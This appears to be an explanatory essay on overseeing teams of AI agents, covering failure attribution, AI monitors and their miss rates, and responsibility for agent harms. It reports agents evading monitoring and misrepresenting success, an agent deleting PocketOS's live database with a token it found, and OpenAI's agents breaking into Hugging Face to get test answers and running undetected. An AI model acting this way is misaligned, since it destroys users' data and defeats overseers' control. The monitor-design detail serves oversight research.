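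Language models were worse than the experts at first but have improved a great deal. The table compares the best of three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried in 2025 with the newest result, which Guo and colleagues published in October 2026. None of the methods had access to the correct answer to the task.

| | Short runs by automatically assembled teams (126) | Long runs by Magentic-One (58) |
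|---|---|---|
| Right agent, by chance | 29.1% | 12.0% |
| Right agent, 2025 | 51.1% | 53.4% |
| Right agent, 2026 | 66.7% | 58.6% |
| Right step, by chance | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Right step, 2025 | 16.6% | 8.8% |
| Right step, 2026 | 54.0% | 31.0% |

On the short runs, the 2025 methods were worse than chance at finding the step. Most of the improvement since then seems to come from better models. The simplest method shows a model the whole trace and asks it for the step. This method's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 50.0% on the short runs and from 3.5% to 24.1% on the long ones.

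A method that finds the step in 31% of long runs would still mislead a developer more often than it helped her. It is more useful across many runs, where Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified which Magentic-One agent caused the most failures. A developer could therefore learn which agent to improve first, even if she couldn't trust the diagnosis of any particular failure.

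Some higher scores come from runs with planted errors, which can be easier to find than natural ones. Guo and colleagues reached 80.9% on another set of Magentic-One runs, in which researchers had planted the errors. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that the wording of a single step can reveal a planted error. In 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, a simple word-counting classifier found every planted error by reading each step in isolation. It could not have noticed contradictions between steps, as diagnosis normally requires. On a different benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 54.5% of the natural ones.

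The labels can also miss where a failure began. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace the errors in 95 failed runs back to their origins. The error typically entered about 18% of the way through the run. In 37 of the 88 runs that came from Who&When, it entered before the step that human experts had marked as decisive.

Wang and colleagues also searched the raw text of the whole Who&When collection, without relying on a model to read it. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter had crashed the orchestrator, and the software connecting the agents had then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. In most of these runs, the human annotators blamed some other agent. This was almost inevitable, because the label format required them to blame an agent and gave them no way to blame the connecting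 software.

### The evidence is often in the trace

Wang and colleagues found that in 72% of the 95 failed runs, the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the run ended. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed the error.

For the shop, this would mean the mismatch in column names was probably visible early on, for example in a message where the database worker listed its new columns. A person who compared that message with the coding worker's file could have stopped the work, but the message alone would have looked like an ordinary list of columns.

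### Why a successful rerun proves little

When a run fails, people usually change something and try again. A successful second run does not show that the change fixed the cause, because agents vary from run to run and the second attempt might have succeeded without the change.

Suppose the developer rewrites an instruction after a failed migration, and the next migration works. Beforehand, she thought her change was equally likely to fix the problem or do nothing. If the system would succeed 40% of the time without a fix and 95% of the time with one, a single success should raise her confidence in the change from 50% to only 70%. Three successes in a row would raise it to 93%.

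Results can vary widely between runs of the same task. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reran 536 failed runs from three frameworks on difficult web tasks, up to three times each, without changing anything. This fixed 6.90% of them. The study also reran 54 successful runs three times each. Of these 162 new attempts, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. All the runs used the model setting meant to minimise randomness in its output.

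One rerun got the right answer without the missing evidence. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, and the agents had failed because the pages they extracted did not contain the weather records. The rerun had no records either, but it correctly answered 30% and noted that it had relied on general historical patterns. A developer who checked only the answer would have marked the failure as fixed.

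A better test keeps everything before the error the same. Luan and colleagues recorded every model output and tool result, replayed them up to a chosen step, and let the agents continue live from there. One correction at a step that looked suspicious repaired 20.15% of the failures, compared with 3.73% at a random step. The experiment could not separate the benefit of choosing the right step from the benefit of better instructions at that step.

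Even a replay with a correction needs to be compared with a replay without one. Huang and colleagues found that, in one system that solved maths problems, replay rescued 42.1% of failed runs without a correction and 49.4% with one, a difference that chance could explain. On a different set of questions, the figures were 1.0% and 42.0%. Someone who saw only the replays with corrections would think the corrections had helped about equally in both cases, when only the second comparison gave clear evidence of a benefit.

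### Prices that rose without an order

Agents can also cause a bad outcome when no run fails, and the clearest evidence comes from software other than language models. Software that sets prices automatically became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied its effect on margins, the gap between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays.

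Margins rose at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it. The published summary gives no percentage, but in a 2020 working paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues estimated that margins increased by 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted it and did not change where only one did.

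The gains appeared only where the programs competed with each other, which suggests that they weakened competition. If the software merely helped stations set better prices, a station without competitors should have gained too. Competition could weaken if, for example, each program quickly matches a rival's price cut. A cut then wins no customers, and every station does better by keeping its price up.

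The economists did not know when each station adopted the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how the station set its prices. Stations that adopt may also differ from those that don't, so the study used decisions made at the companies' headquarters to separate the effect of the software from those differences. The price pattern could have arisen without an agreement, but the data doesn't rule out an agreement or other human involvement. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), by two of the same economists, mentions the possibility of collusion among the adopters of one supplier's software.

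Suppose a station owner approved every price by hand. If the margin started at 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would bring it to about 10 cents. Each price the owner saw would be within a cent or two of the last and close to that of the station across the road, so there would be no reason to reject it. The owner could veto any price and would probably feel in control throughout, but would have almost no control over the overall rise in the margin.

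Bohr, who writes about governing such systems, argues that it is a category error to apply tools designed for human oversight of individual outputs to coordination spread across many agents. Better explanations of each price would not help the owner see the rise in margins, because the rise isn't a property of any one price. The economists could see it because they compared stations across whole markets over several years.

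The study shows that software can produce a harmful joint result while each program does what its owner wants. Pricing programs are much simpler than AI agents, though, and language-model agents may not behave the same way.

### What a person would need to see

An overseer would need information about the team as a whole, and what she needs depends on the kind of failure.

| Failure | What might reveal it |
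|---|---|
| Information lost in a handover | A comparison of what one agent had found with what the next one received |
| An error passed on | A link from each claim to the place where it first appeared |
| Agents that share a mistake | Each agent's answer before discussion, and which model produced it |
| Coordination that nobody ordered | A measure of the joint result, such as margins across a market |

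Some of these measures take little effort. The shop could test saving an address and reading it back, which would expose the mismatch in column names without anyone reading a trace. But it is hard to think of the right measure beforehand. A count of addresses, for example, would not have caught this fault.

A record that follows one piece of work across all the agents is more general. For a single customer's address, the record might show that the database worker read the address from the old table, that a rule from the orchestrator marked it invalid, that the rule came from a message at eleven o'clock, and that the testing worker never used the address. Each entry already exists in one of the agents' traces, but without this record the developer would have to find all four and put them in order.

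She would not need to examine every handover. Guo and colleagues used a model to estimate which earlier steps each decision relied on, then checked only those connections. On three sets of runs, this meant examining 13% to 23% as many handovers as a full check, and it found the decisive step at least as often. Knowing which agent had used which information gave mixed results, but checking whether the agent had used it correctly improved accuracy on all four sets where they tested this. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly reports that removing irrelevant detail from the evidence raised one method's accuracy at finding the decisive step by 8.1 points, to 50.0%.

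Bohr proposes going beyond records made after the event, with logs of the interactions between agents, live monitoring of how they coordinate, points at which a person can intervene, and limits set in advance. The last two matter because a person who sees a problem develop between agents also needs something to act on. In the petrol example, a regulator might be able to limit margins, whereas a single owner could only change one station's prices.

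Such displays could also do harm. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns that superficial monitoring could make an unreliable system look trustworthy. It also warns that readers may take an automatic label as a full explanation when several causes may have combined. In Microsoft's test, green check marks appeared whether or not the agent had met the requirement, which suggests how easily a display could create misplaced trust. Message logs help only while people can understand them, and Reid and colleagues list communication that drifts beyond human understanding among the possible failures of multi-agent systems.

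Most of the evidence for these ideas comes from tests without human overseers. Guo and colleagues scored their method against labels, and Huang and colleagues measured whether runs succeeded after a repair. Bohr's framework is a proposal. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, studied people, but examined how early builders of multi-agent systems understand transparency, which they describe as still poorly defined for such systems.

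The ParallelPilot tool comes closer because it showed developers how tasks depended on each other, but Long and colleagues did not measure whether it helped developers catch faults between agents. Researchers could test this by planting a mismatch like the one between the two column names, giving some overseers the separate traces and others a record that joins them, and counting how many in each group find the mismatch before the release.

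## Can AI systems do part of the overseeing?

Someone would still have to read a record that joined all the agents' traces, and the developer already has more to read than she can manage. Many companies therefore leave the first reading to an AI monitor, which checks agents' actions and blocks them or passes them to a person. There are usually three layers. An online monitor checks each action before it runs and can stop it. An offline monitor checks agents' transcripts afterward and flags anything suspicious. People then examine the few cases that reach them.

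### How automatic approval works

Claude Code's auto mode, which now replaces most permission prompts, is an online monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it decides whether to allow each action. Simple rules first allow reading and searching files, which change nothing, and editing files inside the project, which the developer can undo later. Most other actions, such as running a command, fetching a web page or starting another agent, go to a classifier, a language model instructed to allow or block them. Auto mode also suspends very broad rules that users have written, such as one approving every Python script, because the riskiest commands would otherwise never reach the classifier.

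The classifier works in two passes. The first answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model rereads the same material and reasons about it before deciding.

Anthropic's engineers give the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. They also withhold the results of the agent's tools, because an attacker can plant instructions in a file or web page. As a result, if an agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

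Delegation needs extra checks because a worker takes its instructions from the orchestrator, and a classifier that checks only the worker would mistake them for the user's. Auto mode therefore also runs the classifier when the orchestrator assigns a task, while the classifier can still compare the task with the user's request, and again when the worker returns its results. A flag at the start can stop the delegation, but a flag at the end only adds a warning for the orchestrator. In the shop, the orchestrator's order to skip faulty addresses came mid-migration, between these two checks. The classifier would still have checked the worker's command, but it would have treated the order as the developer's.

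When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, Claude Code ends the process instead. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve a few kinds of action, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside service. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

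These rules bring a person in when the agent keeps running into blocks. If the classifier wrongly allows one disastrous action, nothing alerts her.

Other monitors have a similar structure. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, a product page from a British AI safety company, describes a monitor in which rules settle 55% of actions and a cheap model sends about 6% to a stronger one. The monitor blocks or passes to the user fewer than one action in 1,000.

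### What people see of 30,000 agents

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it oversees the agents that work on its own research and engineering. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents them as a way to inform the public. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, the proposed measures of oversight are how much agent activity the company monitors, how long review takes and how often monitors flag something.

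In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that a monitor screens every action there before it runs. Business Today also gives the results for the later layers. The weekly number of flags in the table comes from Anthropic's August risk report, which Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) cite in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*.

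| Layer | Unit | What it handled | What it stopped or passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online monitor | Decisions | More than 1 billion in August | About 1 in 47,000 blocked, or some 21,000 in the month |
| Offline monitor | Transcripts | Total not published | 1 to 2 in every 1,000 flagged, or about 100,000 a week |
| People | High-priority cases | About 50 a week | Not published |

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research use these figures to estimate what share of transcripts people examine. If 100,000 flags are one or two in every thousand transcripts, the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If each case is one transcript, the 50 that people examine are one in every one to two million.

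This estimate is rough because decisions, transcripts and cases are different units. A transcript can contain many decisions, and a case could draw on several transcripts, so dividing 50 cases by a billion decisions would be meaningless. The published counts may also cover different activity or divide it up differently. A billion decisions in August is about 226 million a week, or only two to five per transcript, which seems too few for agents that often work for hours. The true share could be several times higher or lower and still be tiny.

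People see only about one flag in 2,000, and automated filters and AI-written summaries determine which one. That small share does not prove that oversight is weak, because people would lose little by leaving the other transcripts unread if the 50 cases included every serious incident. But Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries and the human review that follows them.

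OpenAI's arrangement is similar. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from the company's reports that monitors passed on between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' runs for review. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, people see only interactions that look problematic, and OpenAI defends this partly because it limits how much human reviewers read. Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored.

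### How many harmful actions get through

A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it allows. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. It might, for example, treat the shop developer's request to move the addresses into a new table as permission to delete the old ones before anyone has checked the copies.

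The classifier's miss rate depends on the test. It was 11% on the commands that Anthropic also showed to human testers. On synthetic attacks that Apollo Research designed, it fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. No test covers the full range of what agents do, and 52 actions are too few for a precise estimate.

The number of blocked decisions is hard to interpret without a reliable miss rate. If all 21,000 blocks in August were correct and the monitor missed 17% of harmful decisions, about 4,400 harmful decisions would have gone ahead. If only half of the blocks were correct, the number would be about 2,200 at the same miss rate. The published block rate is very low, which could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed many harmful decisions.

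### False alarms when harm is rare

An accurate monitor can still raise mostly false alarms, because harmless actions vastly outnumber harmful ones. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. The table applies this rate and the 17% miss rate to a hypothetical million actions.

| Share of actions that are harmful | Harmful actions blocked | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
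|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. In the last row, a person who received every alarm would find a real problem in about one in 50.

The lower rows are probably more realistic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success were about as common. If a session has 100 actions and a bad session contains one harmful action, 2% of sessions is one action in 5,000.

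The 0.4% rate can't apply to Anthropic's own agents in August. At that rate, a billion decisions would have produced about four million wrongful blocks, but there were only about 21,000 blocks of all kinds. The company may have improved the monitor, or many of the billion decisions may have been trivial ones that fixed rules settle.

How much work a false alarm creates depends on which monitor raises it. When the online monitor wrongly blocks an action, the agent tries another way, and a person may never notice. When the offline monitor wrongly flags a transcript, a person or another system has to examine it. Spending ten minutes on each of 100,000 flags a week would take more than 400 full-time reviewers. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes the same strain in cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many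 of them false, and routinely miss the important ones.

Filtering out more false alarms reduces people's workload but lets more harmful actions through. Auto mode's first pass alone missed 6.6% of the actions that overstepped users' wishes and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second pass cut the wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. That may be a good trade for a developer who would otherwise switch off all checks, but a bad one where a single miss could wipe out customers' records. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

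### What a monitor can't recognise

A monitor's misses matter more if the agent makes the same ones. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often build monitors from their own models, so a monitor may overlook what the agent overlooked, just as a testing worker can repeat a coding worker's error. The overlap can grow over time. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) explains that code and tests written by agents accumulate in a company's codebase, where reviewers use them to judge what is normal. An agent's consistent blind spots can then end up in the tests meant to expose them.

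Agents may also be getting harder to monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, outside evaluators reported a flaw in October 2026 that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaw.

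A monitor's approval also covers only what the monitor checks. Auto mode's classifier judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it, so it would have no basis for blocking a harmless command that creates a column with the wrong name. The published figures cover thousands of agents but count single decisions and single transcripts, and a monitor that examines these one at a time will usually miss a mismatch between two agents' work. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), which follows one operator on one platform, reaches a similar conclusion. Testing worked well for behaviour the operator could see directly, but the clearest failures were in less visible things such as backups, automated recovery and the completeness of the monitoring itself. Additional AI reviewers helped, but the operator could not treat their verdicts as the truth.

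### When a flag reaches a person

Even a correct flag helps only if somebody acts in time. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Online monitors usually block one action at a time, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, so an agent can keep trying other routes while people investigate.

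A surge of alarms would make the delay worse. At 50 cases a week, people would need almost two years to review 5,000 flags from a single incident. Reviewers would surely work faster in an emergency, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

### Is it still human oversight?

Supporters of this arrangement argue that people who set rules and judge hard cases have more real control than people who approve everything. A person who answers hundreds of prompts spends most of their limited attention on commands that were never in doubt. A rule applies to every action, including those taken at night by an agent whose transcript nobody opens. Auto mode lets users specify which systems to trust, which kinds of action to block and which exceptions to allow. The developer could add a rule against leaving out any customer's record, which would then constrain all the shop's agents. Under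 Baum and Laux's definitions, setting such limits in advance is a form of on-the-loop control.

Some evidence supports this view. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions. People also chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

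The comparison is also between monitors and people who approve actions carelessly. Anthropic's engineers acknowledge that someone who carefully checks every action might do worse by switching to auto mode. The case for monitors is therefore strongest where people have already stopped checking carefully, which seems to be common.

Critics reply that people who see only hard cases gradually lose the knowledge to judge them, because unused skills tend to fade. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients. When a monitor flags a possible breach of the rules, a reviewer must decide whether the agent made a defensible judgment or discriminated against the client. That takes knowledge of banking, which someone who has spent a year sorting alerts may have had little chance to acquire. Reviewers may also fail to form an independent view. According to Help Net Security,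 agents submit code with their own explanation of it, and reviewers tend to accept the stated purpose.

Pistillo and colleagues add that review becomes harder as agents take on more abstract work. A person can test whether code runs faster, but if agents also set the research priorities, people may no longer know which goals the agents are pursuing or why. Citing economic research on organisations, they warn that people tend to ratify options prepared by others, so whoever prepares the options largely makes the choice, even when a person formally decides.

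Critics also object that control passes to whoever builds the monitor. Auto mode comes with more than twenty default rules for blocking actions. Users can change these rules but not Anthropic's instructions for interpreting a user's consent, and most of the misses came from that interpretation. A developer who never opens the settings relies entirely on Anthropic's idea of what counts as dangerous.

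It can be hard to tell who sets the rules inside the companies that build the models. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied safety methods from other industries to a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. The documents describe several mechanisms that enforce policies, such as access controls and lists of permitted commands, but not who writes the policies. They identify someone who can expand a model's use before an audit is complete, but nobody who can scale it back. Carlucci and colleagues stress that people with these roles may exist inside the companies, but outsiders can't check whether anyone notices when many small exceptions add up to a much looser policy.

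A person can't supervise a monitor by looking only at what it escalates, because those cases include its false alarms but not the cases it missed. Approving every action by hand doesn't solve this either, since people often approve harmful actions without noticing the harm. Setting rules gives her more control only if she also learns about the rules' failures from a source other than the monitor.

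One way to choose transcripts for review is to sample them at random. If a reviewer reads 50 a week and 2% of sessions contain a severe misrepresentation, the chance of finding at least one is 64% in a week and 98% in four weeks. But if a problem occurs in one session in 100,000, the reviewer would come across it about once in 38 years on average.

Mitchell and colleagues suggested planting errors to test reviewers, and the same method can test how well monitors catch rare problems. Pistillo and colleagues point out that US airport security already tests its staff this way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray displays. They recommend planting flaws across agents' work and measuring how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers behind them. Apollo Research, which has an interest because it makes and tests monitors, has run such tests on Anthropic's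 and OpenAI's automated checks. Nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers. The results might also be too favourable, because people and models can behave differently when they suspect a test.

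## Who is responsible for what the team does?

Suppose the monitors and the human reviewers all miss the database worker's mistake, and a customer's order never arrives because her address is missing from the shop's records. She asks who is responsible. The developer never told an agent to drop an address. The company that makes the coding agent knows nothing about the shop's customers, and the worker is software, which can't apologise or pay for the lost order.

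### The responsibility gap

Philosophers usually hold people morally responsible for a harm only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can undermine both conditions. Nobody writes the rules that such a machine ends up following, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict everything it will do. If it causes harm even though both took proper care, it would be unfair to blame them, and there is nobody else to blame. Matthias called this the responsibility gap.

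The problem of many hands is older than the responsibility gap and can arise without an unpredictable machine. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described how so many officials contribute to a government decision that none of them seems to have enough control or knowledge to answer for the result. The shop has both problems. The developer could not foresee that the worker would skip addresses in an unusual format, and the loss also depended on the vendor's choice to suppress permission dialogs and on the shop's failure to keep a backup. *Uncovering the gap* argues that the responsibility gap is not really a separate problem, because either it reduces to the problem of many hands or we have to accept that a collective, such as a company, can itself be responsible.

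In 2021, Santoni de Sio, who co-wrote the original account of meaningful human control, and Mecacci divided the gap into four.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame or punishment | Nobody at the shop was careless enough to blame for the lost addresses |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain to the people affected what happened and why | The developer can't tell the customer why the worker dropped her address |
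| Public accountability | An explanation that citizens can demand from an institution | A city uses similar agents for its housing list and can't explain why a family has disappeared from it |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing the harm is their job, and who can do it | Nobody at the shop had the task of checking migrations |

One gap can exist without the others. The developer might reconstruct exactly what happened and explain it to the customer, even if nobody deserves blame. Active responsibility is the only one of the four gaps the shop can address before anything goes wrong, by giving somebody the task.

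### The person nearest the failure

In practice, people usually find somebody to blame when an automated system fails. The blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even if she had little power to prevent the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, because the operator shields the technology and the companies behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from the force of a crash.

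After the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors brought criminal charges against the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not against Uber. The driver was partly to blame because she had been looking at a phone. But Uber had decided to have one person alone monitor a car that nearly always drove itself without trouble, a job in which attention tends to fade. People in a moral crumple zone may have done something wrong, but their share of the blame is much larger than their share of the control.

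Passi and Singh expect the same with AI agents. Companies treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise, so users risk becoming what Passi and Singh call "liability sponges". Amazon's outages in March 2026 may be an example. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, internal documents linked a trend of incidents to AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one incident had directly involved AI tools, and that its root cause was an engineer's action rather than AI-written code. The engineer may well have made a mistake, but that explanation doesn't establish how much the engineer could have checked or who decided that engineers should work this way.

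### Is there a gap or an abundance?

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that harm from AI leaves too many responsible people instead of too few. The argument depends on what responsibility means. Kiener sets aside who deserves blame and looks for the people who are answerable, meaning that the victims can ask them to explain and justify what they did. A person is answerable for a harm if they meet two conditions:

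- **Causation**: they caused the harm or contributed to it.
- **Obligation**: they had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

Neither condition requires fault, so Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. The main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Most people would be appalled if he shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the child's parents an explanation, even if he can only tell them that he took every precaution and could not have stopped in time. Kiener argues that strict answerability best explains our reactions to such cases, but concedes that this is not conclusive proof.

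With AI, several people usually meet both conditions. Kiener imagines a self-driving car with software, written by Carol, that makes it speed up when its sensors mistake a gap in fog for a clear road. The car's owner, Dan, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, because sharing responsibility with others does not reduce a person's own. Someone who contributed more can have a stronger duty to answer, and victims may reasonably approach that person first.

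Kiener excludes people whose mistakes had no effect. If Carol's only mistake had been in a backup system that the car never used, she would not be answerable for this crash.

This is a good reply to the claim that nobody has to explain anything, but it does not refute Matthias, who was concerned with blame and liability. A customer could receive honest explanations from everyone involved and still find that nobody deserved blame. Oimann and Tollon (2024) observe that researchers in this debate often talk past one another because they do not state their assumptions about responsibility.

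The abundance of responsibility also creates a practical problem, as Kiener acknowledges. If forty people each owe the shop's customer an explanation of their own small part, she could get forty accounts and still not know why her address disappeared, so someone has to combine them into one explanation.

The obligation condition is harder to meet when the harm arises from the interaction of several agents. Each German petrol station with pricing software contributed to the rise in margins, but it is much less clear that each owner had a duty to guard against the combined effect of their own software and a competitor's. Without such a duty, no owner is answerable for the rise, and there is a responsibility gap after all. A legislator could close it by creating the duty.

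Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, apply the idea to AI agents, arguing that a person who sets an agent's normative agenda is answerable for what the agent does because she had the chance to take precautions. They sort failures by where they occur to help determine who should answer first. The agenda may have left out a concern, the software may have badly translated the agenda into limits on the agent, the agent may have broken those limits, or nobody may have inspected the results. In the shop, the developer would answer first if the agenda never mentioned unusual addresses, and the vendor would answer first if the agenda mentioned them but the agent ignored it.

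### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. This required an access token, which is a password for software. The agent found one in an unrelated file and sent a single delete command, and the live data was gone nine seconds later.

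The backups that Railway kept for PocketOS were lost too, because they were in the same volume, and the most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to pick up cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Readers can use the two accounts to compare what each company controlled.

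| Company | What it controlled | What could have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The files and tokens within the agent's reach, and its own backups | Storing the token elsewhere, or keeping a recent backup with another company |
| Cursor, which made the tool | The software that turned the model's output into commands | A compulsory approval before any deletion |
| Anthropic, which developed the model | The training that shapes what the model does when it meets an obstacle | A model that reliably stopped to ask |
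| Railway, which hosted the data | What a token allows, how deletion works and where backups are | A narrower token, or a delay before deletion |

Any one of these measures would probably have been enough to save the data. So each of the four companies, like Carol and Dan, contributed something without which the data would have survived. On Kiener's account, all four have something to answer for.

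Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest access possible, but admits that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious. If Abdelwahab is right, Crane could have picked a safer token but had little reason to realise it.

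Railway's position is weaker on deletion. Customers who deleted a volume through its dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, while a deletion sent by software took effect immediately. Railway already had this safeguard but had not applied it to the route that agents use. It did so that week for every customer.

Many people online blamed Crane, and Baba Aissa (2026) took the title *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") from one such reaction. The critics were partly right, because Crane relied on backups that, according to Railway's documentation, disappear with the volume, and left a powerful token where an agent could find it. But the fault was not entirely Crane's, since three other companies could have prevented the loss and one of them removed the danger within days. Crane is not impartial either, and in his own account blames Cursor and Railway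 while postponing the question of the model developer's share.

Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The confession, like other explanations agents give of their own work, is weak evidence of why the agent sent the command, and it does not make the agent answerable. In Aquino (2026), *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, Francesca Rossi, IBM's head of responsible AI, takes the usual view that only people can be accountable for what AI produces.

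The confession is more useful as a sign that the agent had the rules in its instructions and broke them anyway. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the token system and the deletion process have to enforce the limits.

### What a second company's agent would add

PocketOS's data disappeared because of one agent, and its record of commands shows the fatal step. Suppose instead that the coding agent had no token and wrote to an agent run by the hosting company, asking it to remove the faulty volume. The host's agent treats the message as the customer's instruction and deletes the live data. (Railway does have an agent of its own, but it holds destructive changes for the user to review, so this host would have to be less careful.)

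In this version, the coding agent deleted nothing, and the host's agent did what a customer's agent requested. Perhaps "the faulty volume" meant the test copy to one agent and the live database to the other, so neither trace contains an obvious mistake. Each company has only its own agent's trace. Finding the decisive step is hard even when everyone wants the answer, and here each company would benefit if the other's agent turned out to have taken it.

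Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, call the underlying problem the legal attribution gap. Current technical standards can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent, whether someone with the right to authorize it did so, or who owns what it produces. For example, a token proves that its bearer can delete a volume, but not that the customer wanted it deleted.

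### Twelve hundred agents and one company

The best-documented incident with many interacting agents, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, raises almost the opposite problem. OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents inferred that its platform might hold the answers to the test and tried to get them instead of solving the problems. The investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents passed their work to two later generations, which ran undetected for weeks.

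Many agents took part, but only a few organisations had any control. OpenAI built the models, reduced their safeguards, designed the test and ran every agent. We can tell that it could have stopped them all without knowing which agent stole a password. The number of agents makes the event harder to reconstruct but doesn't increase the number of responsible organisations.

Hugging Face also contributed causally, because the agents got in through two flaws in the software that processes its datasets. On Kiener's account, it would owe its users an explanation of those flaws. As with Dan's tyres and Carol's software, this does not reduce what OpenAI owes.

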